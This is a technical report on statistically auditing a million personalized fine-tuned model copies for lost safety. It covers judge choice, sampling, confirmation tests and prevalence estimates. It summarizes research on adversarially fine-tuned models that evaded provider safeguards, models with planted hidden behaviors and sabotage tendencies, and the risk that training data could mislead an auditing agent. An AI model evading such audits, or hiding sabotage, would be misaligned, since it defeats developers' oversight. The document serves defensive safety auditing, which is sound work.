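Before auditing the whole fleet, a developer could find out how much each source of variation contributes. It could choose 150 users at random and, with their permission, train two copies for each from the same data but with different seeds. It would then run the same 440 harmful requests through each of the 300 copies four times. With only one copy per user, the developer couldn't tell the effect of a user's data from random variation between training runs.

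The score in test k of copy j for user i can be written as

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

where μ is the average score, u is the effect of the user's data, v is the effect of training randomness and e is measurement noise. Their variances are σᵤ², σᵥ² and σₑ². A standard method called nested analysis of variance compares the variation at each level, using a quantity called the mean square. In the following example, the three variances are assumed to be 16, 4 and 2, in squared percentage points.

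| What varies | Expected mean square | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of one copy | σₑ² | 2 |
| Two copies for the same user | σₑ² + 4σᵥ² | 18 |
| Different users | σₑ² + 4σᵥ² + 8σᵤ² | 146 |

The multipliers are the number of tests per copy (four) and per user (eight). From the last column, the developer would estimate σᵥ² as (18 − 2)/4 = 4 and σᵤ² as (146 − 18)/8 = 16. User data would account for 73% of the variance in a single test of a single copy, training randomness for 18% and noise for 9%. If the effects followed bell curves, the 95% margins of error would be about ±4 for the user variance and ±1 for the training variance.

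The rest of the audit would depend on which source caused most of the variation. If it was user data, the auditor could look for the kinds of users whose copies had changed most. If it was training randomness, knowing about the users would help little, but retraining a bad copy with a new seed might repair it. If it was noise, the auditor would need more tests per copy before calling any copy unsafe.

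Repeating the test reveals only the noise that changes between runs. If the judge consistently misreads one user's slang, the error appears in every test of both copies, and the analysis counts it as an effect of that user's data. People would need to check some of the judge's decisions to catch such errors. A second set of requests would show how much the scores depend on which requests are used.

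*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends stating how large a change a test could miss. In the example, the average of four tests has noise of about 0.7 points, so the pilot could reliably distinguish two copies only if they differed by about two points or more. The paper also found that a single overall score could hide a change confined to a few kinds of behavior.

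### A shifted mean or a fat tail

The evidence supports a drop in average safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes small open models less safe, although some models and training methods show no loss or even an improvement. Safety also varies around the average, most clearly between languages and between kinds of training data.

This evidence does not establish a fat tail, meaning that extremely unsafe copies are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Five seeds or a dozen hand-picked models are too few to reveal the shape of a distribution. However, the experiments on unusual harmless examples show how a fat tail could arise: most users' data might have little effect, while a few users' data removes much of their copies' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Whether this happens depends on how many users have such data, which no one has measured.

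Even the pilot would not settle how many copies are unsafe, because very different fleets can have the same variance. In the example, the variance of the copies' true failure rates is 16 + 4 = 20. A bell curve with that variance and a mean of 10% would put fewer than one copy in a million above 40%. But the variance would also be 20 if almost every copy failed on 10% of the harmful requests and about 2,500 copies per million failed on all of them. A random group of 150 users would have about a 31% chance of including someone with one of those 2,500 copies. If only 100 copies in the million were unsafe, as in the running example, the chance of including someone with an unsafe copy would be about 1.5%.

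The main gap is data from real people. Unlike the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, one person's emails and chats may be repetitive, emotional, in several languages or full of private references. Most of the experiments also used models with eight billion weights or fewer. Researchers could get a first estimate of how much safety varies from person to person with the personalization benchmark that Sui and colleagues used. They would train two adapters for each of the 100 or so users in a task and test them for refusal.

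## Testing a single copy

Before auditing many copies, an auditor needs a reliable way to decide whether one copy's failure rate exceeds the threshold. A fixed list of harmful requests, with one response to each, can miss failures that occur only in the user's usual setting, and chance affects the score.

### From prompts to a verdict

The auditor starts by choosing prompts. Suppose one in 1,000 of a user's requests is harmful, and the copy complies with 10% of those. A request drawn at random from the user's traffic then has a 0.01% chance of producing a failure, so the auditor would need about 10,000 requests to see one. It is cheaper to test each kind of request separately and combine the results:

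f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

Here w_k is the share of the user's requests that are of kind k, and f_k is the copy's failure rate on that kind. If the auditor tests harmful requests separately, about ten prompts will produce one failure. The auditor can take the shares from the user's logs, but has to guess them for requests the user hasn't made yet.

The auditor then adds the context the copy normally receives, such as the system prompt and remembered facts about the user, and writes the prompts in the user's languages. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that several deliberately altered models looked fairly safe on a standard list of harmful requests but gave harmful answers when the requests resembled their training data. A personal copy receives requests that resemble its training data all the time, because the same person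 writes both.

Next, the auditor collects several responses to each prompt and passes them to a judge, along with the user's profile when the risk depends on the user. The choice of judge can change the result. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models label the same 35,005 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. The judges agreed on 89.1% of them, but Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 8.3% as complying and Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6%. A copy could pass a 7% limit on complying responses with one judge and fail it with the other, so the developer has to specify the judge along with the threshold.

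Finally, the auditor compares the estimated failure rate and its margin of error with the threshold. The copy passes if the whole range is below the threshold and fails if the whole range is above it. Otherwise the auditor needs more prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 randomly drawn prompts with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. For a threshold of 0.001%, it takes about 300,000, which is impractical for one copy, let alone a million.

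### Comparing the copy with the base

The auditor should also give the base model the same prompts in the same context. If the list happens to contain many difficult prompts, both scores will look bad, but the difference between them will change little.

Let C be 1 if the copy fails on a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for the base model. With n prompts and one response from each model, the variance of the average difference is

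[Var(C) + Var(B) − 2Cov(C, B)]/n

If the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance is positive, which reduces the error. Suppose both models fail on the same 9% of prompts, only the copy fails on another 3%, and only the base model fails on another 1%. The copy's failure rate is then 12% and the base model's is 10%. The next table gives the number of prompts needed for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence.

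| Quantity estimated | Variance per prompt | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy's failure rate | 0.1056 | about 1,010 |
| Change from the base, different prompts for each model | 0.1956 | about 1,880 per model |
| Change from the base, same prompts | 0.0396 | about 380 |

An auditor can also use the paired comparison to test a copy against an absolute threshold. If the earlier audit accurately measured the base model's failure rate on the same kind of prompts, the auditor can estimate the copy's rate by adding the change found in the paired comparison. This doesn't work if the user's context changes the base model's failure rate, because the earlier audit didn't include that context.

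Pairing saves little when the base model almost never fails, because the variance of B and the covariance are both close to zero. It is most useful for difficult requests that the base model sometimes gets wrong. It also helps locate the cause of a problem. If both models fail when given the user's remembered facts, retraining the adapter probably won't fix the failure. Pairing also cancels some of the judge's mistakes, but not those caused by the copy's own style.

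### Why one response per prompt is not enough

Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A prompt "flips" if the five responses at one temperature don't all get the same label from the judge.

| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
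| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice, small rounding differences in the graphics processors probably change a token occasionally, and the rest of the response changes with it. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. OpenAI's *Model optimization* warns developers that model output is non-deterministic.

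The judge gave different labels to identical responses from Qwen 2.5 on nine prompts, so it caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. The range of 5% to 12% therefore reflects inconsistency in the judge as well as in the models. Many flips were between refusing and partly complying. Across all temperatures, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

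This randomness can make a safe copy look worse than its base. Suppose a copy and its base are equally safe, and each complies half the time with a tenth of the prompts and never with the rest. With one response per prompt, they will disagree on 5% of the prompts, or about 20 in a list of 400. If the auditor collects m responses per prompt from each model, the variance of the measured difference is

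[Var(c − b) + W/m]/n

where c and b are the probabilities that the copy and the base model fail on a given prompt, and W is the average of c(1 − c) + b(1 − b). Pairing reduces the first term but not W, which comes from the randomness of the responses. Adding new prompts reduces both terms, so it improves the average more than repeating old ones does. Repetition is useful when the list is fixed, or when the auditor needs to know which prompts fail.

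Repeating a request also helps the auditor find rare failures. If a copy complies with a certain request 5% of the time, ten responses have a 40% chance of showing it at least once, and the auditor needs 59 for a 95% chance. For Llama, Larsen found that a single response matched the most common label among five responses for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But if the auditor used the most common label, a copy that complied twice in five attempts would count as refusing, so the auditor should average the responses instead.

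### What providers check today

OpenAI and Microsoft automatically test models that customers fine-tune on their services. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts, each with its own pass threshold. If too many responses fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide doesn't state the thresholds or the number of test prompts. It advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

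Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the model and blocks deployment if harmful responses exceed an acceptable rate. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, its general evaluation service uses one GPT-4o model to generate adversarial tests and another to label the responses. Microsoft's *Data privacy* adds that the company filters prompts and responses in real time once a model is deployed.

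Microsoft keeps only the final verdict of the fine-tuning check, "deployable" or "not deployable". This limits the customer data it stores. But a developer that kept only verdicts for a fleet couldn't see how close each copy came to the threshold or whether copies were getting less safe from week to week.

Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to the data. In a forum post titled *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports retraining a model on an old dataset with the same seed and settings, and says it failed OpenAI's check after passing earlier. A reply says that OpenAI rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests a fault in the check. This is one person's account, but a developer that checks a fleet repeatedly would need to keep the test constant or retest old copies whenever the test changed.

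These services are also shrinking. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including their fine-tuned versions, on January 14. Microsoft described itself as the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026. A developer that trains adapters for an open model on its own servers has to supply its own checks.

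### An agent that reads the training data

A fixed check can miss many adversarial models. Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight, all of which got past existing safeguards. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no examples in most of their training sets but flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset.

Egler and colleagues instead used an auditing agent, a language model that plans its own investigation and chooses its tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes earlier agents built for alignment audits, which look for tendencies such as sycophancy and hidden goals. An agent that checks fine-tuned models can compare them with the base model, but it also has to avoid flagging harmless models.

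The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, without any additional training. It could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset and ask the base and fine-tuned models the same question. It could also run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions, rewrite them to match the training data and execute Python code. After about 20 steps, it gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

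The researchers tested the agent on the eight adversarial models and five benign ones, all based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The benign training sets were Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein data, texts in Kashmiri and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, or 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows how often the agent flagged an adversarial model at three false positive rates.

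| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus data summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
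| Training data and questions, ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of unsafe copies at a false positive rate of 1%, while the fixed benchmark alone detected 19.4%. Even at that false positive rate, the agent would flag about 10,000 safe copies in a fleet of a million.

The training data help the agent decide what to test. Instead of guessing which of countless possible requests might produce a bad response, it can form a theory about what the model has learned and write prompts to test that theory. Reading a few examples may not be enough, however. If only 1% of the examples are harmful, an agent that reads 20 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing one. A summary of the whole dataset enabled the agent to catch a model trained on such data, which it had usually missed without the summary.

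A personalized copy may have been trained on someone's private messages. A developer could run the auditing agent in an isolated workspace and keep only the score, but the agent would still read the messages. Egler and colleagues also warn that an attacker could put text in the training data to mislead the agent. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but a more skilled attacker might succeed.

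Pooling gave the best result without any false positives. A supervising agent read the reports from ten audits and gave its own score. Before scoring, it could also read the full transcripts and investigate further. When the only tools were the training data and questions to both models, pooling raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with those tools cost about $1.

Ten audits of one copy may all miss the same problem, because they use the same language model, tools and instructions. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of detecting any unsafe copy, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. If every audit detected the same 20% of unsafe copies, running ten audits would detect no more of them than running one. The experiment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because the supervisor did more than count alarms.

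### How far to trust the detection rates

The results at low false positive rates depend on very few benign audits. With all tools, allowing one more false alarm in 100 audits raises the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. The AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial audit scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.811 with all tools and 0.849 with the training data alone, so the extra tools did not clearly improve the agent overall. The researchers also set the thresholds using the same audits they used to measure detection, so detection on new copies might be lower. A developer would need separate benign copies to set a threshold.

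Thirteen models are also a small sample. Repeating an audit 20 times shows how consistent the agent is on one model, not how well it would do on a new one. Each adversarial model accounts for 12.5% of the adversarial audits, so replacing one could change the detection rate by up to 12.5 percentage points. If each model counts as one observation, an agent that raised no alarms on five benign models could still have a false positive rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

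For a personalized fleet, the bigger problem is how to define "benign". Egler and colleagues labeled models by the purpose of their training, but training with a harmless purpose can also weaken refusal. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. If the agent gave such a model a high score, the study counted a false positive, but an auditor who defines an unsafe copy by its failure rate might count a correct detection.

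Small losses of safety are hard to classify because the base model isn't perfectly safe either. A persistent agent can eventually get a harmful answer from almost any model, so one bad answer doesn't show that fine-tuning caused harm. The auditor has to try the same approach on the base model and compare the success rates. The 56.2% detection rate applies to deliberately altered models, and the rate for copies made less safe by ordinary personal data is unknown.

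### Newer auditing agents

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and current models may make better auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An agent questions each model and tries to identify the behavior. *AuditBench*, from Anthropic, reports results for 13 sets of tools. The most effective tools used a second model to write varied prompts for the target. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped mainly with easier targets. Some tools produced accurate evidence by themselves but did not help the agent, which might ignore the evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm on a model without one.

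*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five models, three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and two that were benign. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. But the sample was small, training had not taught the saboteurs to hide their behavior, and a developer can't assign a person to each of a million copies.

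*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) may be suitable when the auditor can't read the training data. The method looks for biased content planted in a model's answers on a particular task, such as summarization. It ranks tasks by how much fine-tuning has changed the model's next-token probabilities. It then samples responses to the top-ranked tasks from both the fine-tuned and base models, and searches for content that keeps appearing only in the fine-tuned model's responses. In a personalized copy, that content might just be the user's signature or favorite joke, so an auditor would still have to judge whether it was harmful.

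## Drawing a random sample of copies

A developer that can't test every copy can test a random sample and use the results to bound the prevalence. Inspectors do the same with shiploads of fruit and herds of cattle, and many of the methods below come from the statistics they use. All the fleet figures here are calculated rather than measured.

### When every sampled copy passes

Assume for now that the test never makes a mistake. If a share π of the copies is unsafe, a randomly drawn copy is safe with probability 1 − π, and n copies from a very large fleet are all safe with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The auditor wants n to be large enough that this would happen only 5% of the time:

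(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − π)

If 29,956 randomly sampled copies all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 copies are unsafe.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − π) is close to −π when π is small, n is about 3/π. If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the prevalence is therefore about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above 1%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3, and the auditor needs about 46,000 copies.

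The 95% is the probability that the procedure catches a bad fleet, not the probability that a fleet that passes is good. Suppose 90% of fleets have 100 unsafe copies per million and the other 10% have 10 per million. The worse fleets pass 5% of the time and the better ones 74% of the time, so 38% of the fleets that pass have 100 unsafe copies per million.

By the same figures, a fleet with only a tenth of the permitted number of unsafe copies fails the test 26% of the time, because at least one of them turns up in the sample. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard from the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), uses the term "acceptance number" for the number of infested units that a sample may contain before the inspector acts. Many countries set it at zero for quarantine pests. If an auditor sets it at one, the same claim requires a sample of about 47,400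 copies, but a fleet with a tenth of the permitted number of unsafe copies then passes 92% of the time. An acceptance number of two requires a sample of about 63,000.

### Sampling from exactly one million copies

The formula above treats the fleet as endless. In a real fleet, every copy the auditor tests leaves fewer untested, which helps a little. If d of the N copies are unsafe, the probability that a sample of n contains none of them is

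Pr(none) = C(N − d, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the zero case of the hypergeometric distribution, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies to shipments of salamanders. When d is small compared with N, a simpler argument gives almost the same result. Each unsafe copy escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

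n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/d))

| Unsafe copies in a fleet of 1,000,000 | Tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The auditor has to test only 3% of the fleet if it contains 100 unsafe copies, but 95% if it contains one. In the 100-copy case, that is about 400 fewer tests than an infinitely large fleet would require. A manageable number of random tests can therefore support a claim about how common unsafe copies are, but not a claim that none exist.

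The number of tests needed depends much less on the size of the fleet than on the prevalence of unsafe copies. To find at least one unsafe copy when 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, the auditor needs about 25,900 tests in a fleet of 100,000 and just under 30,000 in a fleet of 10 million. Under a rule such as "test 1% of all copies", the auditor would test far too few copies in the smaller fleet and more than three times as many as necessary in the larger one.

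### Tests that miss unsafe copies and flag safe ones

IPPC advises inspectors not to assume that a test detects every infested unit. If a test has sensitivity Se, a randomly drawn copy is both unsafe and flagged with probability π × Se, so the sample size becomes

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − π × Se)

The auditing agent described earlier has a sensitivity of 56.2%, which raises the number of copies to test from about 30,000 to about 53,300. The finite-fleet version gives about 52,500 tests if 100 copies are unsafe and 461,000 if 10 are. If only one copy is unsafe, no sample is large enough, because even an audit of the whole fleet would catch it only 56.2% of the time. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that proving a disease is absent in cattle would require a perfect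 test on every animal.

The result also depends on the sensitivity being right. If the agent caught only 30% of the copies that ordinary personal data had made unsafe, 53,300 tests without a detection would support a limit of about 1 in 5,300, not 1 in 10,000.

False alarms are another problem. With a false positive rate of 1%, 53,300 tests would produce about 530 false alarms and, if 100 copies per million are unsafe, about three true detections. Only about one flag in 180 would identify an unsafe copy. A rule that fails the fleet at the first flag would therefore fail even a perfectly safe fleet.

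One response is to allow a certain number of flags. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a method that accounts for both kinds of test error and calculates the largest number of positive tests consistent with a prevalence below the limit. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives an example in which the target prevalence is 1% and a region passes if fewer than 15 of 500 people test positive for tapeworm. It also warns that an auditor who overestimates the false positive rate will allow too many positives and may pass an infected region.

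This method works poorly when unsafe copies are very rare. In 53,300 tests, a fleet with no unsafe copies would produce 533 flags on average, and one with 100 unsafe copies per million would produce 536. The standard deviation is 23, so a difference of 3 flags could easily be due to chance. Telling the two fleets apart with a 5% risk of each type of error would take about 35 million independent tests, 35 times the number of copies.

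### Confirmation testing

The practical solution is to retest flagged copies more thoroughly. Meletis and colleagues explain that studies of rare diseases usually assume there are no false positives, because veterinarians investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. The assumption fails if nobody investigates the positive results.

In the example, about 536 copies need a second test. Suppose this test detects 90% of the unsafe copies it receives, wrongly confirms 1% of the safe ones as unsafe, and makes mistakes independently of the first test. False alarms then fall from 533 to about five, and true detections from 3.0 to 2.7. A person could then examine the remaining eight or so copies.

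The second test can be slow because it covers only 1% of the sample. The auditor could measure each flagged copy's failure rate directly. A 1% threshold requires 299 prompts per copy, which would take about 160,000 responses for the flagged copies, compared with 16 million for all 53,300 copies.

A confirmation test can't recover an unsafe copy that the first test missed. It also loses a few real detections, so combined sensitivity in the example falls to 50.6% (0.562 × 0.9), and the auditor needs about 59,200 copies instead of 53,300. A second run of the same agent may repeat the first run's mistake, so a more independent check by a different judge or a person would be more useful.

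### Correcting an estimated prevalence

An auditor may want to estimate the prevalence instead of only setting a limit on it. The share of copies flagged is a biased estimate, because some flags are false and some unsafe copies get none. If F is the false positive rate, the expected share of flagged copies is

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × F

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

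π = (p − F)/(Se − F)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve women (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 3.1%, and correcting for these rates lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

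The standard error of that estimate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The variance of the corrected estimate has three parts:

Var(π) = [p(1 − p)/n + π²Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)²F(1 − F)/r]/(Se − F)²

Here n is the size of the main sample, m is the number of units known to be positive in the validation study, and r is the number known to be negative. Most of the uncertainty in the HIV example came from the last part, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

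The same part would dominate in the fleet, because the 1% false positive rate comes from only the 100 benign audits that Egler and colleagues ran. Even if each audit counted as an independent observation, the uncertainty in that rate alone would add a standard error of 1.8 percentage points to the estimated prevalence, about 180 times the 0.01% the auditor wants to measure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose using a small pilot to decide how to divide the validation work between positive and negative cases. In a fleet where almost every copy is safe, nearly all of that work should go to copies known to be safe.

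Even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly, the estimate would be too imprecise. With 536 flags in 53,300 tests, it would be 0.01%, with a 95% margin of about ±0.15 points. With 500 flags, it would be −0.11%, which is impossible, and chance alone would produce a negative estimate about 45% of the time. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen suggested performs poorly because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. The correction helps when a few percent of copies are unsafe. At 0.01%, the auditor should instead confirm the flags and count the unsafe copies.

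The correction also assumes that the test has the same error rates on the sampled copies as on the validation copies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how well a language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler also found a case where using one model's correction for both models ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. An auditor who measures error rates on copies that write standard English shouldn't assume the same rates for copies that write in slang or Kashmiri.

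### More copies or more prompts per copy

So far each copy has received one complete test. When the auditor wants the fleet's mean failure rate, the number of prompts per copy is also a choice. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling: the auditor first draws n copies and then gives m prompts to each. If S² is the variance of the copies' true failure rates and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the randomness of a single response, the variance of the estimated mean is

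Var = (1 − n/N)S²/n + W/(nm)

More prompts per copy reduce only the second term, while more copies reduce both. But each new copy has a fixed cost, such as loading the adapter and assembling the user's context. If that costs c₁ and each prompt costs c₂, the total is n(c₁ + mc₂). *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of university lecture notes, gives the best m for groups of limited size. When the supply of prompts is unlimited, the formula becomes

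m = √[(W/S²) × (c₁/c₂)]

The pilot example described earlier had a mean failure rate of 10% on harmful requests and a variance between copies of 20 squared percentage points, or 0.002, so W is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.002 = 0.088. If preparing a copy costs as much as 20 prompts and the budget equals the cost of 100,000 prompts, the best m is √(44 × 20), or about 30, which leaves enough for 2,000 copies.

| Prompts per copy | Copies | 95% margin on the mean, in percentage points |
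|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,761 | ±0.85 |
| 10 | 3,333 | ±0.35 |
| 30 | 2,000 | ±0.31 |
| 100 | 833 | ±0.36 |
| 440 | 217 | ±0.62 |

Using 10 to 100 prompts per copy works nearly as well, so the auditor needs only a rough idea of the variances. Running a full 440-prompt benchmark on each copy doubles the margin. Stevenson explains this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Here ρ is 0.002/0.09, or 0.022, so the design effect at 440 prompts per copy is 10.8. The auditor's 95,480 responses therefore carry as much information as about 8,900 responses from different copies.

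These margins assume that each copy gets its own random set of prompts. If all 2,000 copies get the same 30, an unlucky choice of prompts affects every copy, and adding copies doesn't reduce the resulting error. If failure probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, the margin would be about ±7 points instead of ±0.3.

The best plan for estimating the mean is a poor way to find rare unsafe copies, because a random sample of 2,000 copies has only an 18% chance of including any of the 100 unsafe ones. To find them, the auditor should give each copy just enough prompts to expose an unsafe one, then move on to the next. Suppose safe copies almost never fail on the chosen prompts, so one failure is enough to send a copy for confirmation. At the same costs, the most efficient number of prompts per copy is four if unsafe copies fail half the time, 15 if they fail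 10% of the time and about 57 if they fail 1% of the time.

### Dividing the fleet into strata

The auditor may know, for example, how much training each copy received, which language its user writes in or which topics it handles. Stratified sampling divides the fleet into groups by such a feature, takes a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size. The simplest version samples the same fraction of every group. If the groups are languages, this guarantees that languages with few users appear in the sample, but when unsafe copies are rare, it barely improves the precision of their estimated share.

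Sampling some groups more heavily can help much more. The documentation for the statistics software SAS, in *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, gives the allocation that minimizes the variance for a given cost. The sample from group h should be proportional to

N_h S_h/√C_h

where N_h is the number of copies in the group, S_h is the standard deviation within it and C_h is the cost of testing one of its copies. Suppose that 100,000 heavily trained copies include 90 of the 100 unsafe ones, the other 900,000 copies include 10, and all tests cost the same. The formula assigns half the sample to the heavily trained tenth of the fleet. The auditor then gets the same precision with 36% as many tests as a simple random sample.

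The gain depends on correctly guessing which copies are more likely to be unsafe. If unsafe copies are equally common at every amount of training, the same half-and-half sample gives an estimate with 64% higher variance than a simple random sample would. The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased in either case. The multilingual experiments described earlier give some support for stratifying by language.

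An auditor who can prove that one group of copies is safe can test only the rest. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports a small-scale example with two fixed language-model heads, the parts that turn internal activity into predictions. Sampling only the inputs not already certified as free of a certain error gave the same precision with 82% to 97% fewer queries. A fleet may have a similar group, because the adapter of a user who has never supplied training data still has ΔW equal to zero. If 600,000 copies are in this state and the base model has passed its audit, the 100 unsafe copies must be among the other 400,000, and about 11,800 perfect tests are enough. This applies to failures that come from changed weights, not to those that depend on who is asking.

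Strata also let the auditor correct for test errors group by group. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault alarms in industrial machinery, assumed that reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% to 10% of easy cases but 15% to 30% in a group with many hard ones. It corrected each group's results separately.

Making a separate promise to each group takes many more tests than making one promise about the whole fleet. For a language with 50,000 users, a limit of 1 unsafe copy in 10,000 means ruling out five unsafe copies, which takes about 22,500 perfect tests, or 45% of that group.

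### Stopping early

An auditor who tests copies one at a time may not need the full sample. If the acceptance number is zero, the fleet fails at the first confirmed unsafe copy, so the auditor can stop there. If the tests make no errors, finding that copy takes about 10,000 tests on average when 100 copies per million are unsafe, and about 1,000 tests when 1,000 copies per million are unsafe.

Continuing after a failure is riskier. Suppose an auditor finds one unsafe copy in a planned sample of 30,000 and extends it to 47,400, the size that would have allowed one failure if chosen from the start. A fleet at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

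The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, builds repeated checks into the plan. The auditor chooses a bad prevalence and a good one, here 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. After n tests with k confirmed unsafe copies, the results are more probable in the bad fleet than in the good one by a factor of about

10ᵏ × e^(−0.00009n)

To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the auditor fails the fleet when this ratio reaches 19, passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise tests another copy.

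| Unsafe copies found so far | Fail the fleet if the latest was found by test | Pass if no more are found by test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32,700 |
| 1 | – | 58,300 |
| 2 | 18,500 | 83,900 |
| 3 | 44,000 | 109,500 |

A fleet with 1,000 unsafe copies would usually fail after about 2,000 tests. A fleet with 10 has a 72% chance of passing at the first opportunity, and finding a single unsafe copy no longer makes it fail. But the auditor can't know the number of tests in advance, and a fleet between the two chosen levels may need many tests.

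### Mistakes that spoil a sample

These calculations all assume that every copy covered by the claim had a known chance of selection. IPPC allows inspectors to choose units for convenience or to look where they expect pests, but warns that such samples can't be used for statistical inference about the other units. Meletis and colleagues list four things to define before sampling: what counts as a case, the population the claim covers, the period it covers, and the prevalence the survey should be able to detect.

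Dormant users make the population harder to define. Suppose 400,000 of the million copies belong to people who have stopped using the service, and all 100 unsafe copies are among the other 600,000. A sample of 29,500 from the whole list with no unsafe copies would include only about 17,700 active ones, so it would support an upper limit of about 1 in 5,900 on the rate of unsafe copies among active users. The developer could exclude dormant copies from the claim and test each one when its owner returns. Drawing copies from a day's request log isn't a good substitute unless the auditor corrects for usage, because it selects heavy users more often.

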